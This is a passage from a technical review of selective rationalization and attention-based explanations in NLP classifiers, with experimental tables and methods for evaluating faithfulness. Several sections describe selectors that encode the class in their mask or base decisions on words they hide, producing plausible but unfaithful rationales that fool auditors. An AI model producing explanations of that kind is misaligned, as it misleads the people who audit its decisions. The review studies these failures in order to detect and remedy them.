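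Their results also include FEVER and MultiRC, on which the hard model in ERASER scored zero without gold rationales. When selecting about a fifth of the text, A2R scored 36.7 on FEVER and 19.3 on MultiRC, and the swapping method scored 40.4 and 24.1. A random fifth would score about 20 and 19, given the share of gold tokens in each dataset. Hard selection without gold rationales therefore works to some extent on FEVER but is still barely better than chance on MultiRC.

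Hu and Yu add a guide model that reads the full text, weights every token and predicts the class. Its training does not depend on the selector. Early in training, the guide's weights, with some noise added, steer the selector. Later, training focuses more on making the hard predictor's output match the guide's. The guide is then removed, leaving only the hard selector and predictor. In the palate experiment with 20 epochs on first sentences, this method scored 59.0, while A2R scored 0.6. But FR, a hard method in which the selector and predictor share an encoder, scored 52.9 without a soft predictor. Both newer methods also estimate gradients differently from A2R, so their lead may not come entirely from the guide or the shared encoder.

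The guide did not prevent collapse from every bad start. When Hu and Yu began with a selector that had learned to signal the class by keeping or dropping the first token, their method also collapsed on two of the three aspects at the strongest setting.

A more radical approach is to judge each selector only by a predictor trained for it. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) keeps a population of selectors. It freezes each one, trains a new predictor for it from scratch, and scores the pair on classification and on the length and continuity of the rationale. The better selectors are more likely to pass on their parameters, which the program recombines and randomly alters to form the next generation. In the game, this means computing the last column of the table for each candidate. The barrier remains, but a search that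 compares separate points can jump from a loss of 2 to a loss of 1 without crossing it.

On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts with marked evidence of hate speech, the method scored a token F1 of 42.6, compared with 36.2 for the best competitor, the method of Hu and Yu. Its classification score was lower, at 69.7 compared with 73.9. It also recovered when the starting population included a selector trained to pick the first token. Each run took about 78 minutes instead of 4, with small networks and posts of at most 30 tokens. Ruggeri and Signorelli say parallel computation would shorten this considerably. The method selected nothing on posts without hate speech, which is a sensible rationale, but the predictor can infer the class from the empty selection.

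In *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), the teacher plays much the same role for a small selector as gold rationales do in the game. But a teacher that was itself stuck would pass on its mistake, and accuracy might not reveal this, since it barely reflected the problem in the planted-cue experiment.

FRESH and the single model in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* avoid getting stuck by removing the feedback loop between selection and classification. To do this, the single model gives up the guarantee that unselected text has no effect on the prediction.

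### From convexity to a preference for soft selection

The two theorems suggest a simple argument for the common advice to use soft selection. Soft selection has a convex objective, so it cannot get stuck as hard selection can with its concave one. Without gold rationales, nothing else will free a stuck selector.

An experiment in the paper that proved the theorems is evidence against this. To find out why A2R had failed on palate after 20 epochs of training on first sentences, the experimenters set $\lambda$ to zero, so that only the soft loss trained the selector. It still chose the first sentence in 97.3% of reviews, with an F1 of 2.2. The experimenters suspect that the predictor was saturated. An overconfident predictor's output hardly changes when the weights change, so the selector receives almost no gradient. The convexity result applies to the loss after the predictor has fully adapted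 to each set of weights, but real training starts from a particular predictor, and a bad one can hold back a soft selector too.

A direct comparison of the rationales is even less favorable to soft selection. Liu and colleagues trained an attention model on class labels and kept its heaviest tokens, about 15% of each text, the same share as the hard selector chose:

| Dataset | Attention, token F1 | Plain hard selector, token F1 |
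|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 41.8 | 66.5 |
| Beer, aroma | 49.2 | 65.8 |
| Beer, palate | 38.9 | 51.2 |
| Hotel, location | 19.0 | 52.6 |
| Hotel, service | 16.0 | 46.8 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 20.6 | 35.6 |

The hard selector outperformed the attention model on all six datasets, even though it had no remedy for interlocking and its training loss used no gold rationales. As in the comparison by Lei and colleagues, part of its lead probably comes from a penalty on scattered selections, which the attention model lacked. But the plain hard selector could not have won so clearly if interlocking were usually as damaging as in the planted experiments.

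The theory better supports using soft selection during training. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, studied inputs in which only one of several segments determines the class. They compared a soft loss with a hard loss averaged exactly over the segments, which eliminated sampling noise. The hard loss gave the selector only a weak training signal at first, because a classifier that trains mostly on irrelevant segments learns slowly. The soft loss improved the selector quickly at first, but the signal then faded because the classifier could predict well even with weight on irrelevant segments.

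Their formulas for a simple linear model with two classes show how the soft and hard losses differ. Suppose half the selector's weight is on the correct segment. When the classifier is still weak (a strength of 1 in their units), both losses push the selector towards that segment at about the same rate, 0.047. At a strength of 10, the soft loss's rate has fallen to 0.008 and the hard loss's has risen to 0.087.

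Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore trained with the soft loss first, then the hard one. They counted how often a model both focused strongly on the true evidence and gave the right class a high probability. On a version of HateXplain with simple word vectors, the share was 4.6% for soft training, 2.7% for hard training and 21.6% for the combination. With a self-attention layer added, the shares were 9.2%, 23.4% and 24.6%, so starting with the soft loss improved little on hard training. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* had tried a similar schedule in A2R, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, and the results were slightly worse in almost every setting.

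## Whether either kind of rationale shows what the model used

Researchers have judged most of these training schemes by agreement with human annotators, which is evidence that a rationale is plausible, not that it is faithful. A soft highlight can be unfaithful by leaving out words that the classifier used, and a hard rationale can be unfaithful because the selector may base its choice on words that it never passes to the classifier.

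### Mixed states and small weights

An attention weight applies to a token's contextual state, not to the token itself. In a recurrent classifier, the state at the final full stop of the example review can summarize all 14 tokens. If the classifier puts all its weight on that state, the highlight shows only the full stop, even though the classifier relied on "superb" and "works".

Even without this mixing, a word with a small weight need not have a small influence. Suppose a soft mask multiplies each word's vector by its weight, and "slow" has a weight of 0.01. A later layer that multiplies by 100 restores the original vector. Layer normalization, a standard step in transformers, rescales vectors to a fixed size, so it has nearly the same effect when it acts directly on the shrunken vector. Only a weight of exactly zero destroys the information, because no later multiplication can restore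 it.

Attention averages the states, which makes recovery harder but not impossible. A large enough vote can make up for a small weight, as in the earlier example of a word with a weight of 0.03 and a vote of −10.

### Testing attention by changing it

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of trained classifiers. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

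For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Most of their classifiers used a recurrent network, but for contrast they also trained some that processed each word without its context. The ranges cover the two classes in each dataset:

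| Dataset | Attention and gradient, recurrent | Attention and gradient, no context | Attention and deletion, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Posts on hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |

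A tau of 0.37 means the rankings agree on just over two-thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. Jain and Wallace concede that the order of the many irrelevant words adds noise, and that gradients don't definitively show what a model used either. But noise would not explain why agreement is so much better without context. The difference is probably because the recurrent network mixes information from different words.

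The second test changed only the weights and kept the trained classifier and its states fixed. Shuffling the weights 100 times per text often barely changed the output. The test then searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that moved the predicted probability by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights favored "waste" and the new ones favored "was", but the predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.01 with both. The search found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are strong evidence and moving weight away from them changed the prediction.

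Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They asked only whether the attention weights rank the states by their influence on the classifier's output, regardless of which words the states represent. In trained classifiers that sorted questions and reviews into five or ten classes, they set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one.

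Removing the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention shows what the model used. But when a network attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90% of texts. Some of these cases are not evidence against attention, because several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic.

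Serrano and Smith then removed states one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking of the states should change the class after few removals. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed context into the states, ranking by gradients took fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, ranking by gradients took fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it took more. In models without this mixing, ranking by attention did about as well or better.

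Both studies therefore find attention most trustworthy where each state represents a single word. Neither tested a transformer such as BERT. Transformers mix information from different words in every layer, so there is little reason to expect raw attention to be more faithful in them.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence on correlations but object to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, after training, without requiring that an attention layer be able to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers one of several possible explanations, and that finding another does not make it false.

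Wiegreffe and Pinter first gave every state the same weight during training. F1 fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.964 to 0.960 on the news articles. Shuffling the weights should make little difference if a classifier hardly needs attention, so they excluded the news articles and the sports posts, where Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlations. They also retrained the same model with different random seeds, and on the records of patients without diabetes this alone produced quite different weights.

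Next they trained an adversary, a complete second model, to match the original's predictions with different attention weights. This is a fairer test because one set of parameters has to work for all texts. The adversary had considerable success. On IMDB it kept an F1 of 0.905 while its weights differed from the original's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69.

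Finally, they fed the weights of both models to a simple network that processes each word without context. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The ordinary recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
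| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights helped the simple network on every dataset, and the adversary's weights harmed it on two of the four. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter, and the table supports this. But the IMDB result also supports the opposing view. There, the adversary classified as well as the original model while using weights that harmed the simple network, which has no access to context. Its highlights would also have misled a human reader, who could not have detected the problem from its accuracy. Ordinary training tends to put weight on useful words but does not guarantee it.

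Later work has not settled the dispute. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to make attention more faithful, including sparser weights and extra training objectives for individual words. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone needs attention to be faithful when gradients and similar scores already exist. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested whether attention helped people understand a model and concluded that it cannot serve as an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides had argued mainly from experiments, and takes a mathematical approach instead.

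*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) examines plausibility, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had distinguished from faithfulness. In 2026, Muscato and colleagues still treated attention as a practical substitute for an explanation. That is defensible if users treat the weights as a rough guide and test them, for instance by deleting the highlighted words, but it does not justify telling users that the other words had no effect.

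### What the selector can hide

Hard selection justifies the claim that the predictor did not use the excluded words. This claim does not extend to the selector, which reads the whole text and whose choice of words remains unexplained.

In the extreme case, the selector classifies the text by itself. Suppose it keeps the first token of every positive text and the second token of every negative one, and the program replaces all other tokens with zeros. The example review becomes "A" followed by 13 zeros. A negative review that begins "The plot drags" becomes a zero, then "plot", then more zeros. The predictor only has to check which position is filled, so it can be as accurate as the selector's hidden classification, even though the rationales do not explain that classification.

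The usual penalties do not discourage this. With the weights that Lei and colleagues used, "acting is superb" has a penalty of $7\lambda_1$, while the meaningless single-token rationale has a penalty of at most $5\lambda_1$.

The guarantee of exclusion still holds, because replacing "superb" with "dreadful" cannot change the output if the mask stays fixed. But if the selector runs again on the altered review, it may keep "slow" instead of "A" and flip the prediction. An auditor who checks the rationale for gendered words would find none in "A", even if the selector had based its decision on them.

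Deleting the unselected tokens and closing the gaps would hide the positions of the selected tokens, but the selector could still signal the class to the classifier in other ways. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that keeps one word for a positive text and two for a negative one. A selector could also keep a comma for one class and a full stop for the other.

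*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls this kind of failure degeneration and illustrates it with a selector that keeps either the first or the last word. Degeneration differs from interlocking, in which the selector may be stuck on real but weaker evidence, though in practice one can lead to the other. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a beer review from which the hard method selected only a hyphen and still correctly predicted a negative aroma rating. The paper explains that an untrained selector may happen to pick hyphens more often in negative texts. The predictor learns this pattern, and its success then rewards the selector for picking more hyphens.

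### A proof that masks can carry the class

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that such codes can be the best solution to the training objective. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the class, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty rises with the number of selected features. Under these assumptions, the best solution selects at most one feature.

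The proof counts the possible masks. A mask that keeps at most one of 14 tokens has 15 possible values, each of which can stand for a class, and two classes need only two of them. Once the selector has predicted the class, it can output the matching mask, while selecting three words of real evidence would incur a larger length penalty. The penalty is meant to make rationales readable, but it therefore favors encoding the class over showing the evidence. A second result covers uncertain labels, where different masks can stand for different probabilities.

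Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. L2X, a method that trains a selector and predictor together, classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from one selected pixel. To show that L2X was encoding the digit in its choice of pixel, the researchers trained a separate evaluator on randomly selected pixels, whose positions carried no information about the digit. Given L2X's selected pixels, the evaluator classified 11.4% of the digits correctly, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

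The evaluator has to train on random masks, because if it trained on the selector's own masks, it would learn the selector's code for the label and rate the rationales as good. FRESH trains its final classifier on the selected excerpts, so that classifier's accuracy cannot rule out a code either. However, FRESH does not reward its selector for producing one.

Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks, then trains the selector to pick inputs that this predictor can classify accurately. On the digits, the predictor's accuracy was 93.8% and the evaluator's was 86.7%. The method has not been shown to work for text, where most words may be irrelevant. Random selections failed when Liu, Deng and colleagues tried them on beer reviews.

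A jointly trained selector can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal value means a doctor should look at images of the heart, while a normal value makes a chest X-ray more useful. A selector could use the troponin value to choose the right images but leave the value itself out of the rationale. In artificial data with this structure, three jointly trained methods selected the deciding feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it.

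### Signs of coding in text classifiers

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for such codes in text models. They trained a recurrent network to predict each model's decision from its mask alone, without any words. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Source of the mask | Film sentences | News topics | IMDB reviews | Evidence Inference |
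|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.1 | 33.5 |
| HardKuma | 62.8 | 42.4 | – | – |
| FRESH | 52.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 | 38.9 |

The masks carried some information about the class in most cases. Jacovi and Goldberg say this does not prove that the predictors used it. A mask that was not chosen to encode the class might still reveal it, for instance if people take more words to complain than to praise. The gap on IMDB between the jointly trained model and FRESH suggests that joint training makes such coding more likely, but Evidence Inference shows the opposite pattern. All the figures are far from the perfect code of the extreme case.

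The selector can also base its decision on a word it doesn't pass on, and still produce a rationale that looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then passes on "disappointed", which the predictor reads as negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the decision, but the user would think the model had simply misread "disappointed". Comparing the rationale with human ones would not expose this, because annotators would also avoid marking "Iran".

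People may take a highlight to be a summary, chosen before the decision and containing what the decision needs, or evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision already made. A selector trained jointly with its predictor guarantees neither, because it may determine the label before choosing the highlight and leave out the words that the label was actually based on.

Their alternative, which they call predict-select-verify, is to classify the full text, select words, and check that the same classifier reaches the same class from those words alone. They suggest BERT for it, since BERT's original training on texts with missing words prepares it to handle partial inputs. The user can then trust that the selected words suffice for the decision, but cannot conclude that the other words played no part, because the classifier processed the full text when it made the decision.

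Zheng and colleagues go further and argue that a rationale is not an explanation unless people understand how the selector chose it. They replaced single words in sentences from film reviews with near-synonyms and looked at the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5% of these cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for the model of Lei and colleagues. With HardKuma, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. For example, a selector might drop a verb because a noun five words away had changed.

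They also showed graduate students ten of a model's selections and asked them to match further selections to the original or altered sentences. The students matched 45 of 80 pairs correctly, close to chance. The examples gave even trained readers little idea of how the selector would respond to a small change. The task was deliberately fine-grained, however, so people may still learn something from rationales.

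### A third player

The oldest of the main remedies uses the text that the selector leaves out. If the rationale is only a code, the real evidence is still in the unselected words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore adds a third network, which tries to predict the class from those words. With $L_p$ for the predictor's loss on the rationale and $L_c$ for the third network's loss on the rest, the selector pays an extra penalty of

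$$\max\{L_p - L_c + h,\ 0\},$$

where $h$ is the gap that the two losses should have. Suppose that $h$ is 0.4 and the predictor's loss is 0.2. If the third network also does well, with a loss of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3. If it can only guess between two classes, its loss is 0.69 and the penalty disappears.

The paper tested this on an ordinary selector and on one that first classifies the text and then chooses words with the predicted class as an input. Giving the selector the class makes coding easier. The table shows results on beer appearance, in percent, with 10% of the words selected:

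| Selector | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Ordinary, with third player | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Knows the predicted class | 87.1 | 68.4 |
| Knows the predicted class, with third player | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Adding the third player barely changed the ordinary selector's precision, which was already high, but it almost completely corrected the selector that knew the class. Some evidence still remained in the unselected words. On a harder version of the task, containing only sentences about appearance, a network could correctly classify 73.6% of reviews from those words, down from 85.8% without the third player.

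Zheng and colleagues object that a selector could pass the third player's test by selecting all the real evidence and adding a code. The rationale would look complete, but the predictor might use only the code. This objection is strongest when the program closes the gaps between selected words. If it leaves zeros in the gaps instead, the third player receives the inverse pattern of zeros and could learn to predict the class from it, which would restore the penalty.

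### Shared encoders and noise

FR instead uses one encoder for both the selector and the predictor. The encoder processes the full text when selecting and the rationale when predicting, so the predictor's representations are no longer learned only from the selected words. Sharing the encoder also makes the two networks learn at the same speed. In the ordinary design, with separate encoders, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. They report that FR improved F1 by up to 10.3% over earlier methods. They also prove that FR's predictor cannot classify uninformative rationales correctly, but the proof assumes that training has reached the optimum.

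FR copes well with a predictor that has first trained on the opening sentences of reviews. In results that Hu and Yu quote from Liu, Wang and colleagues, it reached an F1 of 57.7 on palate after 10 such epochs, compared with 5.5 for the plain hard method. But FR did not withstand a different bad start that Hu and Yu tested themselves, a selector that had already learned to signal the class through the first token. These are F1 scores on beer aroma as the initial code became stronger:

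| Strength of the code | Plain hard method | FR | Hu and Yu's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 61.6 | 69.3 | 74.7 |
| 65 | 45.9 | 42.8 | 73.6 |
| 75 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 58.5 |

In the last row, FR classified 81.8% of reviews correctly and Hu and Yu's method 82.5%, so accuracy barely showed that FR's rationales were worthless. Hu and Yu add random noise to the guide model's token weights, which disrupts any fixed pattern in the mask, so the predictor gains more from using the words. They add it to the weights because disturbing the mask directly could make training unstable.

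*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) adds noise to the text during training by randomly replacing selected tokens that are probably irrelevant with other words from the dataset's vocabulary. This makes hyphens, for example, an unreliable signal for the predictor, because they are often replaced. Adding this noise to a BERT-based version of A2R improved F1 against human rationales by up to 21% in relative terms, with clear gains on MultiRC and a weaker one on ERASER's film reviews.

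Liu, Deng and colleagues see a flaw in this method. If a replacement word happens to help the predictor, the selector gets credit for the token that the program removed. For example, the selector could be rewarded for a hyphen because the program had replaced it with "stale".

### Spurious cues and pretrained models

A suspicious rationale may be only partly a code. In one experiment in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the model of Lei and colleagues explained ratings of beer appearance with color words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of the reviews began with the color, so the selector could use some colors to signal a positive rating and others a negative one. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. Adding the third player and the predicted class as an input raised accuracy to 80.4%, and the selections then included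 "huge tan" and "thick lacing".

Such cases are hard to diagnose because color may also have some real connection with the rating. A cue in the data would mislead a soft classifier too, and a rationale that reveals it is useful. The selector can also create cues that exist only in the selected text, which is a different problem. Liu, Deng and colleagues describe recent work that attacks the predictor during training so that it relies less on these added cues.

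Pretrained models do not remove the problem. In the noise-injection experiments on film reviews, adding noise improved F1 more than switching A2R to BERT did. A stronger selector is also better at working out the class itself, which a code requires. Liu, Deng and colleagues suggest a newer use for rationales, as cleaned data for fine-tuning large language models. If the rationales contained a code, the large model could learn the code along with the task.

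### Which network each guarantee covers

In every method in the table, at least one network reads the whole text, and the rationale does not explain how that network reached its result.

| Method | Guarantee | Network it covers | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention highlight | None for words with nonzero weights | None | How the states mix words, and what the hidden words contributed |
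| Jointly trained hard selection | With the mask fixed, excluded words cannot change the output | Predictor | Why the selector chose the words, and whether the mask carries a code |
| FRESH | The same | Final classifier | Why the support model gave those words high scores |
| REAL-X | The same, and the predictor never trains on the selector's masks | Predictor | Why the selector chose the words |
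| Predict-select-verify | The selected words alone lead to the same class | Full-text classifier | Which other words influenced the decision |

A hard rationale can guarantee that the predictor did not read the excluded words only if the program removes those words before any layer of the predictor mixes them with the others. Training with a third player, a shared encoder or added noise makes the selector and predictor less likely to develop a code, but the developer still has to check the trained model for one.

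## Setting the length and checking the result without gold rationales

A developer checking a trained model for such a code may have only texts and class labels. They must also decide how long the rationales should be, which token scores to use and which trained model to keep. Published experiments have often used gold rationales to settle these questions, even for methods that didn't use them in training.

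### A length borrowed from annotators

The figure most often borrowed from human rationales is their average length. DeYoung and colleagues cut off soft scores at this length, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) calls this standard practice. The methods it compares highlight 3 tokens in each film sentence, 9 in each hateful post and 15 in each ungrammatical sentence. For FRESH, Jain and colleagues also use the human average, rounded, and use 20% of the text only where no human figure exists.

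Hard methods also use gold rationales to set the length. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, describe a hard selector as unsupervised because its training loss uses no gold rationales. But the loss does include a target share of selected words, which they set at 8 to 20%, slightly above the gold share on each of five ERASER datasets.

The length of the highlight limits the score a method can reach. If a highlight is twice as long as the gold rationale, its precision is at most 50% and its token F1 at most 0.67, even if it contains every gold word. For this reason alone, a developer who guesses the length will often score below the published figures.

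### What a different length costs

The methods differ in what the developer sets and in how much work it takes to change it:

| Method | Setting that controls length | What a new length requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Penalty per selected word | Retraining both networks |
| HardKuma | Target share of selected text | Retraining both networks |
| Sparse prior | Expected chance of keeping a sentence | Retraining both networks |
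| SPECTRA | Budget for the sum of the mask | Retraining both networks |
| FRESH | Share kept by the cut | A new cut and a new final classifier |
| Attention, gradients or LIME | Share kept by the cut | A new cut |

Recutting a hard selector's output without retraining would give the predictor selections of an unfamiliar length.

A penalty weight is the most awkward way to set rationale length because the developer learns the length only after training. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained a hard selector with three penalty weights and, among the reasonably accurate models, kept the one with the shortest rationales. This rule needs only class labels, but trying five random seeds for each weight would take 15 training runs. With a target share or a prior, the developer doesn't have to search for a weight but still has to choose the share.

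With soft scores, a developer can compare many lengths with one trained classifier. Suppose the classifier gives the example review a 0.92 probability of being positive. It returns 0.71 for the top-scoring token alone, 0.80 for the top two, 0.88 for the top three and 0.90 for the top four. A developer who accepts a drop of up to 0.05 would show three tokens. The developer still has to choose the tolerance, and the classifier may give odd results on three isolated words.

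### Choosing the score, length and form for each text

A single length or kind of token score is unlikely to suit every text. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) use the classifier's output to choose both for each text. They build candidate highlights from six kinds of token score, at every length up to a limit, as either separate words or an unbroken span. They then mask each candidate in turn, run the classifier on the remaining text, and keep the candidate whose removal changes the output most.

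In the example review, the limit is three tokens and the change is the fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.92. Attention ranks "superb", "slow" and "acting" highest. Suppose that masking "superb" lowers the probability to 0.70, masking "slow" as well raises it to 0.78, and masking all three gives 0.74. The best attention highlight is "superb" alone, because "slow" was evidence for the other class. If gradient scores rank "superb", "works" and "acting" highest, and masking all three lowers the probability to 0.52, the program shows those three instead.

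The search takes many runs of the classifier because six scores, two forms and ten lengths make 120 candidates for one text. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested lengths in steps of 2% of the text, which made the search about seven times faster on long texts.

They tested the method on BERT-type classifiers, using versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency rescaled so that higher is better for both. The fixed highlights in the table use whichever single score did best on the dataset:

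| Dataset | Compr., fixed words | Compr., fixed span | Compr., all chosen per text | Suff., fixed words | Suff., fixed span | Suff., all chosen per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| MultiRC | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| AGNews | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

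Comprehensiveness rose on every dataset, but this is weak evidence for the method because it picks each highlight using nearly the same quantity. Sufficiency is a more independent test, and the best fixed highlight scored higher on it on all four datasets, though only narrowly on one. The gap was largest on Evidence Inference, where a fixed span scored 0.85 and the full search 0.49. When the program chose only the score and kept a fixed-length span, it retained most of that sufficiency (0.82) and raised comprehensiveness slightly, from 0.55 to 0.59.

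Shorter highlights probably explain part of the loss. When the program chose only the length, the average highlight shrank from 20% to 16% of the text on SST and AGNews, and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference. The reported results also come from measuring change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which does not distinguish a rise in probability from a fall. If masking some words raises a probability from 0.60 to 0.95, the program scores this as a larger change than a fall from 0.60 to 0.40, although only the fall suggests that the words supported the prediction.

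Chrysostomou and Aletras's method chooses the score, form and length of a rationale, but the developer still has to set a maximum length. They used 10 or 20%, the same figures as FRESH. In the sentence "It's just incredibly dull", a 20% limit allowed only "incredibly", while a 40% limit allowed "incredibly dull".

### Accuracy as a guide to the rationales

A developer can train several copies of a hard selector and keep the one that classifies held-out texts best, but that copy may not select the best rationales. The next table compares hard selectors trained without gold rationales with similar ones trained with them. Carton and colleagues supplied gold rationales for all their training texts, and Yue and colleagues for a quarter of theirs.

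| Dataset | Source | Class score, without gold | Class score, with gold | Token F1, without gold | Token F1, with gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Carton and colleagues | 67.2 | 67.0 | 22.2 | 46.5 |
| FEVER | Carton and colleagues | 88.3 | 90.7 | 22.6 | 68.4 |
| e-SNLI | Carton and colleagues | 88.9 | 87.8 | 40.6 | 58.7 |
| Evidence Inference | Yue and colleagues | 46.2 | 46.1 | 8.9 | 25.1 |
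| BoolQ | Yue and colleagues | 62.0 | 57.3 | 19.7 | 43.0 |

On four of the five datasets, a developer who compared only class scores would have kept the selector that agreed less with annotators. On BoolQ, that selector's class score was clearly higher. On FEVER, the more accurate selector also agreed more with annotators, but a developer cannot know in advance whether this will hold for a given dataset.

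Accuracy is a poor guide because a class label contains very little information. In a sentiment task, one strong adjective may be enough to predict the label, and so may a cue that is only correlated with it. Yue and colleagues give the example of a review that mentions a film "received a lukewarm response". Those words help to predict a negative review, though they report other people's opinions. A selector that relies on such cues is accurate as long as the test texts contain them too.

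A second dataset with class labels can expose the problem. Yue and colleagues trained selectors on film reviews and tested them on the short sentences of SST. The class score fell from 87.0 to 45.3 for selectors trained without gold rationales, and from 89.8 to 75.9 for those trained with a quarter of the gold rationales. The gap between the two grew from 2.8 points on the reviews to about 30 on SST. Some of the fall may be due to length, since a selector that keeps about a tenth of a review would keep only two words of a typical SST sentence.

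The tests for whether the mask encodes the class and whether the unselected words still contain evidence also need only class labels. The same is true of counting which tokens the selector picks most often. If these are mostly hyphens or opening words, that is enough to reject the model without gold rationales.

### What erasing words can establish

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also work without annotations if the developer chooses the rationale length in some other way. For one fixed classifier, they show whether its output depends more on the highlighted words than on others. The natural baseline is the same number of randomly chosen words, because deleting a fifth of a text may change the output no matter which words are deleted.

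Comprehensiveness and sufficiency cannot show that the classifier relied on good evidence. "Received a lukewarm response" would score well on both measures if the classifier relied on it. Chrysostomou and Aletras describe a classifier that wrongly predicted from a medical abstract that a treatment had increased an outcome. One highlight of the abstract included the statement that there was no difference, and a shorter one left it out. Both highlights received perfect scores on both measures.

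Repeated evidence causes the opposite error. If "superb" and "works" are each enough to make the classifier confident, deleting either one hardly changes the output, so the highlighted word "superb" looks irrelevant even though the classifier used it. *Learning to Explain* raises this objection and adds that texts with words deleted are unlike the training data.

Carton and colleagues measured how much that second problem matters by giving ordinary BERT classifiers only the words in the human rationales. On MultiRC, deleting everything else raised accuracy from 68% to 74%. Replacing the other words with BERT's mask symbol gave lower accuracy than deleting them on all three datasets. The classifier and the evidence were the same, so the difference came from how the classifier reacted to an unfamiliar kind of input.

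Training the classifier on shortened texts as well as full ones made the two ways of erasing words almost equivalent. But it also inflated accuracy on the human rationales of e-SNLI to nearly 100%, probably because the annotators had followed different instructions for each class and the classifier learned to recognize the resulting patterns. Carton and colleagues conclude that an ordinary classifier underestimates how sufficient a rationale is and an adapted one may overestimate it. A developer without gold rationales could instead mask random words during training, a remedy they attribute to Jacovi and Goldberg.

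These tests suit soft selection better than hard selection. A soft highlight comes from a classifier trained on full texts, so only the erased versions differ from its training data. For a hard selector's predictor, nearly complete texts also differ from the training data. The tests therefore give soft selection a usable but imperfect check on faithfulness when there are no annotations.

### What a few annotations can do

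Many projects described as having no gold rationales could obtain some. DeYoung and colleagues cite research in which annotators could justify their class labels with little extra effort, at least for some tasks. Even 50 annotated texts would be useful for testing. If token F1 varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 50 texts has a standard error of about 0.035. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the one on MultiRC, where token F1 was 0.22 without gold rationales and 0.47 with them, but not a gap of 0.03. The same 50 texts would also give a rough estimate of how long the rationales should be.

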